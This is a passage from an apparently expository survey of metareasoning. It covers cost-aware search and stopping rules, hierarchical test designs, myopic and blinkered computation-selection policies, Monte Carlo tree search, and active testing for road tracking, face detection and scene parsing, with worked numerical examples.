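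A budget is easier to handle if it only has to hold on average. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, prove that Weitzman's policy is still optimal for his boxes in this case if every fee is multiplied by a suitable λ and ties are broken by a suitable rule. A smaller budget corresponds to a larger λ. They also point out that dividing by cost has the odd result of giving the same choices whether every computation costs 0.0001 or 1,000,000.

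### From broad tests to specific ones

A program that searches images usually finds nothing, because most parts of most images contain no object of interest. Blanchard and Geman (2005), in *Hierarchical Testing Designs for Pattern Recognition*, ask when such a program should begin with broad, crude tests. They consider a large set of possible explanations, such as a particular object in a particular position, and call the case in which none of them holds "background". Each test checks for a group of explanations and has three properties:

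- **Scope** is the number of explanations in the group.
- **Power** is the probability that the test returns no when there is only background.
- **Cost** is the computation that the test takes.

The groups form a tree, in which any two groups are either separate or one inside the other. A test must always return yes if the true explanation is in its group, although it may also return yes for background. A no therefore permanently rules out the whole group. When testing ends, the program incurs a cost c* for each remaining explanation, to cover the more intensive analysis that must follow. This has the same effect as running an error-free test, at cost c*, on each of them.

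The analysis depends on the ratio of cost to power. On images with only background, a test with cost c and power β returns no in a fraction β of its runs. Counting c for every run therefore gives the same average total as counting c/β only for the runs that return no. In such an image, each explanation must eventually be eliminated by a test that returns no, if necessary an error-free test at the end. The expected cost of a plan is therefore the average, over its possible outcomes, of the sum of c/β for the tests that returned no.

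If the program is looking for only one explanation, it should run the tests in increasing order of c/β, skip any whose ratio is above c*, and stop at the first no. Putting the test with the lowest ratio first makes that test more likely to do the eliminating, which lowers the average.

For many explanations, Blanchard and Geman prove that going from broad to specific is optimal if every test in the tree satisfies

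c(A)/β(A) ≤ sum of c(B)/β(B) over the children B of A

The children of a group are the largest tested groups inside it, and the child of a single explanation is its error-free test. The left side is the computation needed to eliminate the whole group with one "no" result, and the right side is the computation needed to eliminate it piece by piece. The program should then test a group only after every larger group containing it has returned "yes".

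### The apple and the pear

Blanchard and Geman illustrate the plan with an image that shows an apple, a pear or, most often, neither. One test checks for either fruit, one for an apple and one for a pear, and none of the three misses its target. A fourth test tells an apple from a pear. The program runs the fruit test first and, if the result is yes, runs the apple and pear tests. It runs the fourth test only if both return yes. In the theorem, the charge for survivors represents this last step.

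They give no numbers, so suppose the fruit test costs 1 and has power 0.5, the apple and pear tests each cost 2 and have power 0.8, and each survivor costs 10. The fruit test's ratio is 2, which is below its children's total of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The apple and pear tests' ratios of 2.5 are each below the 10 for their error-free tests, so the condition holds throughout.

In a background image, the program uses 1 unit on the fruit test. Half the time, it goes on to use 4 units on the specific tests and an average of 4 on false survivors. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 units, compared with 6 for the best plan that starts with the apple test and 8 for a plan without the fruit test.

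The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Here it holds when the fruit test costs at most 2.5, but starting with that test stays optimal up to a cost of about 2.81, according to Blanchard and Geman's exact formula for a group with two children.

The theorem covers only the computation used on background images. If the image contains a fruit, the fruit test always returns yes, so the 1 unit of computation it uses is wasted. With the numbers above, the test saves 3 units on a background image and wastes 1 on an image with a fruit, so it is worth including unless more than three quarters of the images contain one. The plan can therefore still be good even if the assumption that background dominates is quite wrong at the start.

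As Blanchard and Geman acknowledge, the assumption that the image is background becomes more doubtful as positive results accumulate. Suppose one image in ten contains a fruit, equally often an apple or a pear, and a pear triggers the apple test as often as background does. The probability of background then falls from 90% to 60% once the fruit and apple tests have both returned yes, and to 47% if the pear test does too. The later choices then depend on costs that the theorem leaves out.

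Blanchard and Geman consider independence the assumption most likely to fail in practice. It requires that, in background images, a false alarm from one test does not make a false alarm from another more likely. But clutter that looks like a fruit may well also look like an apple. Suppose that every background image that triggers a specific test also triggers the fruit test. The fruit test then eliminates none of the images that cause false alarms in the specific tests, and the total for the broad-first plan rises from 5 to 7, compared with 8 without the fruit test. If the fruit test cost 2.4, its ratio would be 4.8 and the condition would still hold, but the broad-first plan would cost 8.4, so the condition does not guarantee that the broad-first plan costs less when tests share errors.

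In simulations with four explanations, Blanchard and Geman made each test's result depend on the result of the test above it. For each setting, they compared the broad-first plan with 5,000 random plans. The broad-first plan was generally best when the broadest test was no more powerful than the tests below it were after a yes from the test above them. It lost when the broadest test was more powerful, because their cost model also gave such a test far too high a cost. They call these simulations very limited.

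They also report an experiment on finding rectangles in cluttered artificial images, where the measured costs and powers easily satisfied the condition at every level of the tree. The broad-first search took 3.25 seconds per scene on average, about 700 times faster than comparing every position with a detailed template, which took 2,338 seconds. The broad-first search left scattered false alarms, but running the template only where that search had found something removed most of them in almost no extra time. The experiment shows how much time a tree of tests can save over exhaustive search, but it did not compare the broad-first order with other clever orders.

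### Deciding when to stop

Two cases with the same entropy can call for different decisions, which is a problem for the common rule of stopping when entropy falls below a threshold. If two cells each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit, and a guess is right half the time. If one of 16 cells has a probability of 88% and the other 15 share the rest equally, the entropy is also 1 bit, but a guess is right 88% of the time. One truthful single-cell test raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% in the first case and from 88% to 88.8% in the second. A program should usually run the test in the first case and not in the second, but one that stops at 1 bit skips it in both.

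Other thresholds have a similar weakness. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviews rules for ending a search for the best input to an expensive function. Some stop the search after a fixed number of trials, or when the best result has not changed for a while. Others stop it when, with high probability, the best result so far is within a set distance of the true optimum. This relaxes the requirement for a guaranteed answer. In the experiments, such rules often used far more resources than the last improvements justified.

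Xie and colleagues instead have the program stop when no untried input has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that, with a suitable rule for choosing inputs, the expected total of loss and cost is no higher than if the program had stopped after its first trial. The guarantee is modest and relies on the program's model of the function, but many other combinations of rules they tested failed to meet it. Their own combination usually matched or beat the others.

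Stopping when the budget runs out takes no calculation, but it doesn't depend on how the search is going. The program may keep computing on an easy problem after its decision can no longer change, or have to stop on a hard one just before a useful result. The budget objective also gives no reason to use less computation than the budget allows. With the eight cells and a budget of 3.5, halving first and testing one cell at a time are equally good, because both always find the target in time.

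Putting a price on computing avoids these problems, but it requires measuring computing and decision quality on the same scale. This is fairly easy in Xie and colleagues' example of a company that tunes a classifier on rented computers, because the rental bill and the business lost by using a less accurate model are both in money. Dutta and colleagues' rule is harder to apply because its price, λ, is in bits, which have no market value.

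The designer mainly needs to get the order of magnitude of the loss from a wrong answer right, because errors in the estimate do little harm when guessing and searching are almost equally good. With the eight cells, the program should guess at once if the loss is below about 2.43 units of cost, and otherwise find the target. If the true loss is 3 but the program assumes 2, it guesses, and its expected total is 2.63 instead of 2.13. If the true loss is 10, the same mistake raises the expected total from 2.13 to 8.75.

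When a program faces many similar problems, its designer can also use a budget to set λ, the penalty per unit of computing time. The designer tries several values of λ on past problems and keeps the one at which average computing time matches the budget. The program then uses more time on problems where computing helps a lot and less where it helps little. This works only if losing an hour matters about equally on every problem. It fails for the patient who may need a ventilator, because the harm from delay depends on her condition.

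## Looking ahead, and the cost of deciding what to compute

A program must bet on whether two fair bits match. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and computing either bit costs 0.1. If the program computes only one bit, the other is still equally likely to match it or not. The expected payoff stays at 0.5, so either computation alone has a gross myopic value of zero. If the program computes both bits, it always bets correctly, and the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.

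A myopic program gives each bit a net value of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and bets immediately. But once it knew one bit, computing the other would have a net value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Computing both therefore has a net value of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which the myopic program misses. It would make the same mistake if the 0.1 were a millionth. Scoring each bit by its expected information gain about the right bet doesn't help, because that is also zero for either bit alone.

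One-step scores also fail when a single computation can't supply enough evidence to change a decision. *Learning to select computations* gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage costs 20, so the manager should evacuate if the probability of heavy damage is above 5%. The manager starts with a probability of 10% for each city and can run slow simulations of the storm. With the starting beliefs in the example, one simulation that shows no heavy damage lowers the probability to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good. A second lowers it to 3.3%, which makes staying better. One simulation is therefore worth nothing, but a plan to run two is worth 0.285 before subtracting the cost of running them.

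Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a myopic reasoner would compute, an optimal one would too. The optimal reasoner could also run one computation and then decide, so if that plan beats stopping, its best plan does too. But a myopic reasoner's choice to stop is certain to be right only if it would also stop in every state that further computations could lead to. The two-bit bet doesn't meet this condition, because a myopic program that knew one bit would compute the other.

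### Planning over one option at a time

The "blinkered" policy of Hay and colleagues looks many steps ahead, but considers only one act at a time:

1. Take one act, and treat the best of the others as if its current estimate were certain.
2. Work backwards to find the best plan that runs any number of computations about this act and then stops.
3. Do the same for every other act, and run the first computation of the plan with the highest net value. Start again once the result is in.

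The work grows only in proportion to the number of acts, and the calculation for a single act is often manageable. Suppose an act's success rate is unknown, with every rate equally likely, and the alternative has a known value. Each simulation of the act returns success or failure and subtracts c from the final payoff. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001.

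Some problems have no such limit. If the act succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the alternative is worth 1/2, the reasoner returns to its initial beliefs whenever its simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures. If a simulation was worthwhile at the start, another is worthwhile then, however many the reasoner has already run.

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy on problems with 25 acts, over a wide range of simulation costs and 1,000 trials. They scored each policy by how far its chosen act fell short of the best one, plus the cost of its simulations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than all the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the cost of a simulation fell, because it soon reached states in which no single result could change its choice. The blinkered policy also beat UCB1, a rule for choosing repeatedly among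 slot machines, even when UCB1 was given a good stopping rule.

The blinkered policy requires each computation to bear on only one act. The two-bit bet breaks this condition, since each bit affects the value of both bets. Even when the condition holds, the policy can miss useful combinations of computations. Suppose the act that looks best is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and its rival is equally likely to be worth 0 or −2. Examining only the first act is useless, because even if it is worth −1, the rival's average is also −1. Examining only the rival is useless too, because it is never worth more than 0, the first act's average. But a quarter of the time the first act is worth −1 and the rival 0, and a reasoner that knew both would gain 1 by switching. The blinkered policy stops immediately, although examining the first act, and then the rival if the first is worth −1, would gain 0.25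 on average, less the cost of an average of 1.5 computations.

Which act to examine first can even depend on an act whose value is already known. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first act is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Examining either of the first two reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the third act is worth 0, starting with the first is better (1.05 on average, against 1.01). If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is better (1.20 against 1.14). No score calculated from one act alone can give both answers. Weitzman's reservation prices are such scores, and they work for his boxes because a searcher must open a box before taking its reward, whereas a reasoner can choose an act without examining it.

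### Learning how much the future is worth

The gross value of beginning to compute lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The myopic value assumes that the reasoner will learn nothing more after one computation, and the value of perfect information assumes that it will learn everything. Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), the method in *Learning to select computations*, learns from practice how to mix them:

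score = w₁ × myopic value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant part − w₄ × cost

The "relevant part" is whatever the computation concerns, such as the damage to one city. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, since a computation may need others to follow it, which also use resources. The method tries a set of weights on many practice problems, records the average net payoff, and uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next set to try.

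In the two-bit bet, the myopic value of the first bit is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.5. Both bits are relevant, so the third quantity is also 0.5. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₄ is 1, the first bit scores 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the program computes that bit. All three values for the second bit are then 0.5, so the program computes it too.

The best mixture depends on the cost of computing. In the simplest test problem, the program receives up to 29 noisy hints about which of two outcomes will happen, then gains 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. When each hint cost 0.001, the formula that best fitted the exact value of a hint was 0.76 times the value of perfect information plus 0.46 times the myopic value, minus 4.5 times the cost. When each hint cost 0.1, the myopic value minus the cost fitted perfectly. Myopic scoring is therefore good enough when the cost is so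 high that the program would rarely compute more than once. BMPS came within 5.2% of the optimal payoff at every cost. Where the optimal policy used more than one hint, BMPS beat the myopic rule by 20% on average.

The second problem is to choose among two to five options with unknown success rates after up to 24 simulations. The third is to plan a route two to six steps long through a branching tree. Each location adds or subtracts 1, and each computation reveals one location's effect. The table gives average payoffs after subtracting the cost of computing.

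| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to calculate for long routes |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The deep Q-network, a general-purpose neural network method, did worse than BMPS although it trained on more than five times as many practice problems. The blinkered policy needed an extension for planning because one location can affect several routes. BMPS reached 98.4% of the optimum on routes of two and three steps, where the researchers could calculate it.

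These are toy problems, and the program had an exact model of its own computations in all of them. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. BMPS is most useful for planning, since the blinkered policy was slightly better than BMPS at choosing an option.

### Looking past the first move

A reasoner that will make several moves can also compute between them. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two closed boxes and the other five. A player chooses a room, then takes the money from one of its boxes. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold 0 or 100. Both rooms are worth 50 on average if the player must pick a box blindly, but if the player can look inside every box after entering, the two-box room is worth 75 and the five-box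 room about 97.

Each room's static value, 50, is its value if the reasoner does no more computing before its next moves. The dynamic values, 75 and 97, are the rooms' values if the reasoner first resolves all uncertainty about where those moves lead. Sezener and Dayan prove that any limited amount of later computing gives a value between the static and dynamic values. With two looks, for example, the larger room is worth 87.5. They define the value of a computation as the expected rise in the static or dynamic value of the best first move.

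The static version can differ from Russell and Wefald's formula. Suppose a program favours move A because its best follow-up is worth 5, while move B is worth 3. The program estimates another follow-up to A at 4, but a simulation will show that it is worth either 8 or 0, with equal probability. Russell and Wefald's formula gives this simulation a value of zero, because the program will play A whatever the result. The static version gives it 1.5, because half the time the program finds a follow-up that is better by 3.

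The static version is right if the program must play both moves without computing anything in between. If it can run the same simulation after playing A, using the same amount of computation, it loses nothing by waiting and may no longer need the simulation by then.

Dynamic values don't solve the two-bit bet. They account for computation done after the first move, but in that problem the bet is the first move. Computing one bit leaves both possible bets at 0.5.

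### Which simulation to run in a game tree

Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for games such as Go, estimates how good a move is by simulating random continuations. Each simulation starts at the edge of the tree of positions explored so far and continues, often to the end of the game. The result updates the average result for every move on the path to that starting point.

The program only needs to choose a good move from its current position, the root of the tree. A simulation therefore matters only if it can change that choice, alone or together with later simulations. Its gross myopic value is the knowledge gradient at the root, which is the expected increase in the highest estimated move value after that one simulation.

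Suppose move A has won 48 of its 80 simulations and move B has won 10 of its 20, so their estimates are 0.60 and 0.50. One more win for B would raise its estimate to 0.52, and one more loss for A would lower its estimate to 0.59. Since one more simulation of either move would leave A ahead, it has a myopic value of zero, although six wins in a row would put B ahead.

The common rule, UCT, avoids this problem by scoring moves differently:

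score = average result + √(κ ln N / 2n)

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and κ is a constant. With κ = 4, A scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so UCT simulates B. It applies the same rule at each position on the way down until it reaches the edge of the tree.

Tuisov shows that three approximations lead from the value of a computation to this rule:

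1. **Ignore later computations.** The program scores each simulation as if it were the last. This leaves out the value of the new positions that a simulation opens up for later ones.
2. **Decide locally.** At each position, the program asks which move is best there, and not how the answer would affect its choice at the root. This leaves out how likely a local change is to carry back to the root, and how much difference it would make there.
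3. **Be optimistic.** The program replaces the expected improvement with a high estimate of each move's value. For results between 0 and 1, a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality states that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with a probability of at most δ. Setting δ to N^−κ gives the second term of the UCT score.

UCT needs only two counts and an average for each move, and it keeps returning to moves it has rarely tried. But it has no rule for when to stop. It also adapts UCB1, which suits a gambler who loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* points out that UCT therefore avoids simulating moves that look poor, even when the results would help the program choose.

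Hay and colleagues changed only the choice at the root and left the rest of the tree to UCT. For each move, their rule calculates an upper limit on how much the choice could improve if the program used all its remaining simulations on that move, and the program then simulates the move with the highest limit. In a separate test with 25 options and budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, rules of this type always did considerably better than UCB1. In Go, the program plays its move once the limit per simulation falls below a threshold, and saves its unused simulations for later moves.

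Hay and colleagues tested this on a 9-by-9 board against the UCT version of Pachi, a strong Go program, with 1,000 games for each setting. The modified program won 64% of its games when both sides had 10,000 simulations per move, a margin too large to plausibly be luck. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. With too few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the simulations saved for later moves added little. However, they chose the threshold by playing against the same opponent, and they did not use Pachi's strongest engine.

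Sezener and Dayan compared their rules with UCT, the rule from Hay and colleagues, and two Bayesian methods. One test allowed at most 128 simulations on a tree with 128 endpoints, where each move went the intended way 75% of the time. The static rule chose best when the endpoints' values were correlated, but it was the only method that used the correlations. When the values were uncorrelated, it tied with one of the Bayesian methods and beat the rest.

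The other test was peg solitaire on a four-by-four board, where the aim is to remove as many pegs as possible. The static rule did best with small budgets, and the dynamic rule tied for first place with large ones. This fits their definitions, since the static value is defined as if no further computing will follow, and the dynamic value as if a great deal will. In both tests, the budget was a number of simulations, not an amount of running time. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that their scores may be worth calculating only when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

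Tuisov derives a rule for finding short routes in a similar way. Suppose a program has found one complete route, and treats exploring a partial route as if doing so would reveal the length of the best route that begins with it. If the errors in its estimates of the remaining distance follow the same pattern everywhere, and every exploration takes the same amount of computation, it should explore the partial route with the smallest g + wh. Here g is the distance so far, h is the estimated distance remaining, and w corrects for systematic error in the estimates. This rule is weighted A*, a common variant of A*. If some explorations take more computation than others, the best order can differ.

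### The regress

All of these scores take time to calculate. A program could work out how much time to give to choosing its computations, but that calculation would take time as well, and so on without end.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) describes a rover on Mars with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover either acts on its current plan or improves it. Lin proves that finding the best mixture of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning itself. Doing so still takes appreciably longer than planning, so the rover would have to divide its time between the two, which is another metareasoning problem. Setting up the calculation may also require running the planning program to the end, after which the rover would no longer need to decide how long to plan. The proof also assumes that the rover knows in advance how the planning program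 will progress.

Even the first level can be hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that can improve its delivery routes in three cities overnight and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by giving three hours to one city and two to another, but with six hours it can save 4 by giving them all to the third city. One extra hour can therefore change how all the hours should be divided, and finding the best division among many cities is NP-hard. Choosing which options to examine before picking one is also NP-hard, even if each takes only one step to examine and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

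These are worst-case results, and small problems can be easy. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot has five units of time to test three sites for precious metals. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan raises its expected payoff from 1.5 to about 2.28, and a myopic rule would find the same plan.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same decision after more computation. The thesis compares this with training a neural network. Random changes to the network take almost no calculation but work badly, while Newton's method calculates each change carefully but slowly. Stochastic gradient descent, which makes many rough changes quickly, often gives the best results.

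A reasoner can end the regress by using a method of choosing computations without asking whether it is the best one. This does little harm if the method is quick and its mistakes are small. In the tornado example, the manager has 24 hours on one computer, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. BMPS took about 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation when there were 30 cities. Even if it had taken 3.6 seconds, the manager would have lost at most one simulation. BMPS led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, however long each simulation took. However, equal division is a weak baseline, and the comparison did not count training time.

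### Quicker ways to choose

One way to save time is to reuse old estimates. After each measurement, a standard greedy program recalculates the value of every possible next measurement. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2010) describes a program that instead keeps its old estimates and gives each one a standard deviation that grows until the next recalculation. The program recalculates an estimate only if the result is likely enough to change which measurement ranks first. By the paper's formula, recalculating is worth 0.40 standard deviations when two measurements are tied, but only 0.0085 when one trails by two standard deviations.

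Tolpin and Shimony tested this by finding the peak of a bumpy mathematical function and by tuning a classifier, running each experiment 100 times. The program needed much less computing time, and its final reward was only slightly lower. It still applies the formula to every measurement at every step without checking whether that is worthwhile, but the formula takes very little time to compute.

Lin's approximation assumes that the agent will never plan again after the present step, although the agent can continue planning because it repeats the calculation at every step. The approximation worked best in simulated problems where good metareasoning could help most, but an agent that used it would still choose not to compute the first of the two bits.

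A program can also learn its policy in advance, as BMPS does. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a related model of human thinking, in which a person learns from experience which strategy suits which type of problem. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the idea to a program that plans by imagining the results of its actions. The program can revise each imagined step up to four times. A component learns in training how much each revision reduces the prediction's error, and the program then keeps revising while the expected reduction is above a threshold.

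This takes little time, but it looks only one revision ahead. It also measures accuracy instead of value, and a more accurate prediction may not change which plan is chosen. Training also takes computation, so a learned policy makes most sense for a program that will have to solve many similar problems.

Other problems have a structure that makes metareasoning easy. The newspaper's problem can be solved quickly if each hour of computing for a city saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that this condition often fails, because many algorithms make no progress while they set up, and some stall until they switch to a different way of improving the solution.

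Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study an agent that chooses between slot machines with unknown odds for a fixed number of rounds. Before each round, it can think further ahead, but doing so incurs a penalty. They prove that it should never do thinking that leaves its next choice unchanged, since it can do that thinking later if it still matters. The same reason for waiting applied in the example of moves A and B. The argument depends on their model's assumption that thinking uses up no rounds and incurs the same penalty at any time.

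Godara and Alemán also prove that thinking ahead never lowers the agent's estimate of a machine. The agent can therefore stop once its estimate for the favoured machine is at least as high as the most that any other could be worth. Together, these results remove much of the calculation. Allowing one step of thinking per round gave the same results as allowing up to eight, so Godara and Alemán consider a low limit near-optimal for this problem. The two-bit bet shows that a limit of one step can fail on other problems.

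A fixed rule takes almost no time to apply. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports a result by Hammar and colleagues (2026) on when a model should stop revising its own answer. The threshold for stopping does not depend on how many rounds are left, so a designer could calculate it once and use it in every round. Icard's simulation showed that a well-chosen fixed rule can come close to an adaptive one. But a fixed rule can also do far worse than a simple adaptive one. In the test of choosing among options, always computing as much as possible averaged 0.20, while the myopic rule averaged 0.60.

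## Machine vision as a sequence of questions put to an image

A player of twenty questions often begins by asking whether the object is an animal, a vegetable or a mineral. Richards (1982), in *How to Play Twenty Questions with Nature and Win*, proposed that perception could begin the same way. A visual system must answer several simpler questions to settle even that one, but Richards argued that because natural objects obey laws and constraints, a few simple measurements can classify an object in some detail. He suggested these simpler questions as the basic modules with which perception starts.

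Geman and Jedynak (1996), in *An active testing model for tracking roads in satellite images*, gave a rule for choosing each question based on the earlier answers. To ask a question, the program ran a filter that compared a small piece of the image with the pattern of a short stretch of road. A statistical model described how the filters respond to each possible course of the road. After each response, the program updated the probabilities of the possible courses and then ran the filter expected to leave the least entropy. The model was simple enough for the program to find that filter exactly at every step. The SPOT satellite images had a resolution of ten metres, at which a two-lane road is only about a pixel wide.

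Geman and Jedynak called this method active testing. A designer can also work out the order of the tests in advance, as a decision tree with a branch for every possible result. Brown University's *Active Testings & MIRACLEs* describes a character-reading program of this kind that the electronics and semiconductor industries used widely. A stored tree saves the computing time needed to choose each test during a run, but it must cover every sequence of results that might occur, while a program that chooses as it goes only has to handle the results it gets.

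### Active testing for faces

Around 2010, the usual way to find a face in a photograph was to run a face classifier at every position and size. This takes more than 100 million evaluations for a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. In *Active Testing for Face Detection and Localization*, Sznitman and Jedynak (2010) kept the classifier but used active testing to decide where to run it.

Their program divides the image into a quadtree, with four regions each split into four more, and so on down to single pixels. It has 30 types of test, 25 of which measure the proportion of pixels in a window that lie on edges, either in any direction or in one of four directions. The window can be as large as the region or up to five times larger. The other five types run the classifier at a single pixel for a range of face sizes.

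The program prepares running totals of the edge pixels beforehand, so an edge count takes only four additions, however large the window. The classifier takes about 56 additions for each face size, plus a multiplication and a comparison. The search goes as follows:

1. The program gives a probability of 1/2 to the image having no face, and spreads the other half evenly over the possible positions.
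2. It runs a test on one region.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the result is r times as likely with a face centred in the region as without one, the program multiplies the region's probability by r and rescales everything so that the total is 1.
4. It scores the tests it has not yet run by their expected information gain and runs the best one. To save time, it keeps track only of regions with a probability above 0.1%.
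5. It stops when nearly all the probability lies on one position or on "no face", or when it reaches a set number of steps.

Step 5 of the preprint gives high entropy as the stopping condition, but this is a slip, because a concentrated distribution has low entropy.

Suppose the program tests one quarter of the image and gets an edge count that is three times as likely if a face is there as if one is not. The probability that a face is there rises from 0.125 to 0.375 / 1.25 = 0.30. The probability for each of the other quarters falls from 0.125 to 0.10, and the probability of no face falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

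For speed, Sznitman and Jedynak replaced Shannon's entropy with the Gini index, another measure of uncertainty. With a single face size, the score of a test is then

u(1 − u) × D

where u is the probability that the face is in the region, and D measures how differently the results are distributed with and without a face there. The program can calculate D once and store it. The first factor is largest at u = 1/2, so the score favours an even split, as in the game with noisy answers. The second favours tests that respond strongly to a face. A large region may have more of the probability, but a face changes the edge count less when the window is much bigger than the face.

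### How much work the search saved

The main test used the Caltech Frontal Face set, 450 photographs of 896 by 592 pixels, each with exactly one face. Sznitman and Jedynak used 50 of them to estimate how the edge counts vary and tested on the other 400. With 13 face sizes, each photograph had about 6.9 million possible combinations of position and size.

The program ran the classifier on an average of 0.14% of these combinations. It found nearly 90% of the detectable faces within 10,000 evaluations, and by 100,000 it was as accurate as the exhaustive search, which reached 98%. On photographs of this size, it needed about a hundredth as many evaluations as a search that checked positions in order from a random start and stopped when it found a face.

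The saving in time was smaller, because the program also had to update its probabilities and choose each test. In images smaller than about 112 by 74 pixels, this extra work took more time than it saved. Active testing helped most with large images, because its total time grew almost logarithmically with the number of possible positions, while the time for the ordinary search grew linearly.

The Caltech photographs suit the method because the faces are at least 100 pixels wide and the whole set shows only 27 people, so the training and test images are probably much alike. A second test used 130 photographs from the MIT+CMU set, some with no faces and others with an unknown number. The program assumed an average of one face per 10,000 pixels and searched until the probability of another face fell below one in 100,000. It used about a tenth as many evaluations as the exhaustive search and was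 slightly less accurate.

The reduction was thus about tenfold here, compared with a hundredfold on the Caltech set. Ruling out further faces takes more computation than finding one, because it means lowering the probability everywhere, and the program took longer on images with many face-like features. After finding each face, it also discarded what earlier tests had shown about which remaining positions were unlikely, and gave them all equal probability again.

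### The cost that the score ignores

The program chooses the most informative test, regardless of how much computation it takes. Each classifier test covers several face sizes, so it takes roughly 40 times as many additions as an edge count.

Suppose an edge count would split the probability evenly but is wrong 20% of the time, so it provides 0.28 bits of information. An error-free classifier test at a pixel with a 5% probability provides 0.29 bits. The program runs the classifier, although the edge count would provide almost as much information with a fortieth of the additions.

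The score prevents the program from using the classifier too early. At the start, each pixel has a probability of less than one in a million, so a classifier test would gain only about 0.00002 bits. The program must first use edge counts to concentrate the probability on a few places. The amount of computation the classifier needs matters mainly later, when some pixels have a probability of a few percent and edge counts and classifier tests have similar scores.

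Counting only additions also exaggerates the difference in time between the classifier and an edge count, because each step includes updating the beliefs and choosing the next test. If that took as long as 1,000 additions, a step with the classifier would take only about 16% longer than one with an edge count. Dividing the information gain by the additions alone would then make the program run too many edge counts. Sznitman and Jedynak did not compare their score with one that accounts for computing time, so their experiments don't show how much time the program lost. It would lose more with a slower classifier, such as a modern neural network.

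### Tests that share pixels

The program updates its probabilities as if the test results were independent of one another once the position and size of the face are fixed. Sznitman and Jedynak acknowledge that this is a simplification, because tests at different levels of the quadtree use many of the same pixels.

In the example above, the first edge count raised the probability of one quarter of the image from 0.125 to 0.30. Suppose the program then tests a slightly larger window around the same quarter and gets an equally favourable result. If it treats the two results as independent, it raises the probability to 0.56. But if a bookshelf in that quarter produced both results, the second adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.30.

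In the face search, this mistake mostly wastes time. The program runs the classifier near the bookshelf, gets a series of negative results and moves on. The mistake can also reduce accuracy if the program has a limited number of steps, or if it counts the same weak evidence against a face several times and concludes too soon that there isn't one.

The program also assumes the classifier is always right. If the classifier misses a face, the program sets the probability of that position and size to zero and never tests it again. If the classifier mistakes something else for a face, the search ends. An exhaustive search with the same classifier makes many of the same errors, which helps explain why the two methods were about equally accurate.

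### Reading a whole scene

*Information Pursuit* (Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues, 2017) extended active testing from one object to a whole scene. The program identifies and locates the plates, glasses, bottles and utensils in a photograph of a dining table. Each question is about one of 1,036 overlapping square patches, which range from the whole image down to squares an eighth as wide. A typical question is which kinds of object are in the patch, and a neural network gives an answer that may be wrong.

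The arrangement of a table makes some answers predictable from others. A plate often has a knife and fork beside it and a glass in front of it, so finding the plate helps a program predict what is in the nearby patches. To represent these relationships, Jahangiri and colleagues divided the table into five-centimetre cells and built a probability model of which objects occur near each other. They labelled about 3,000 photographs by hand. These were too few to train the model, so they also wrote a program that generates artificial table settings.

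At each step, the program runs the classifier with the highest expected information gain about the true answers to all the questions. As in the game with noisy answers, this favors a classifier whose output is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew what was on the table.

To estimate the gain, the program generates many random scenes that fit the evidence so far, together with possible camera positions, and projects each scene onto the image. If half of the scenes have a glass in a certain patch, the program assigns a probability of 1/2 to a glass being there.

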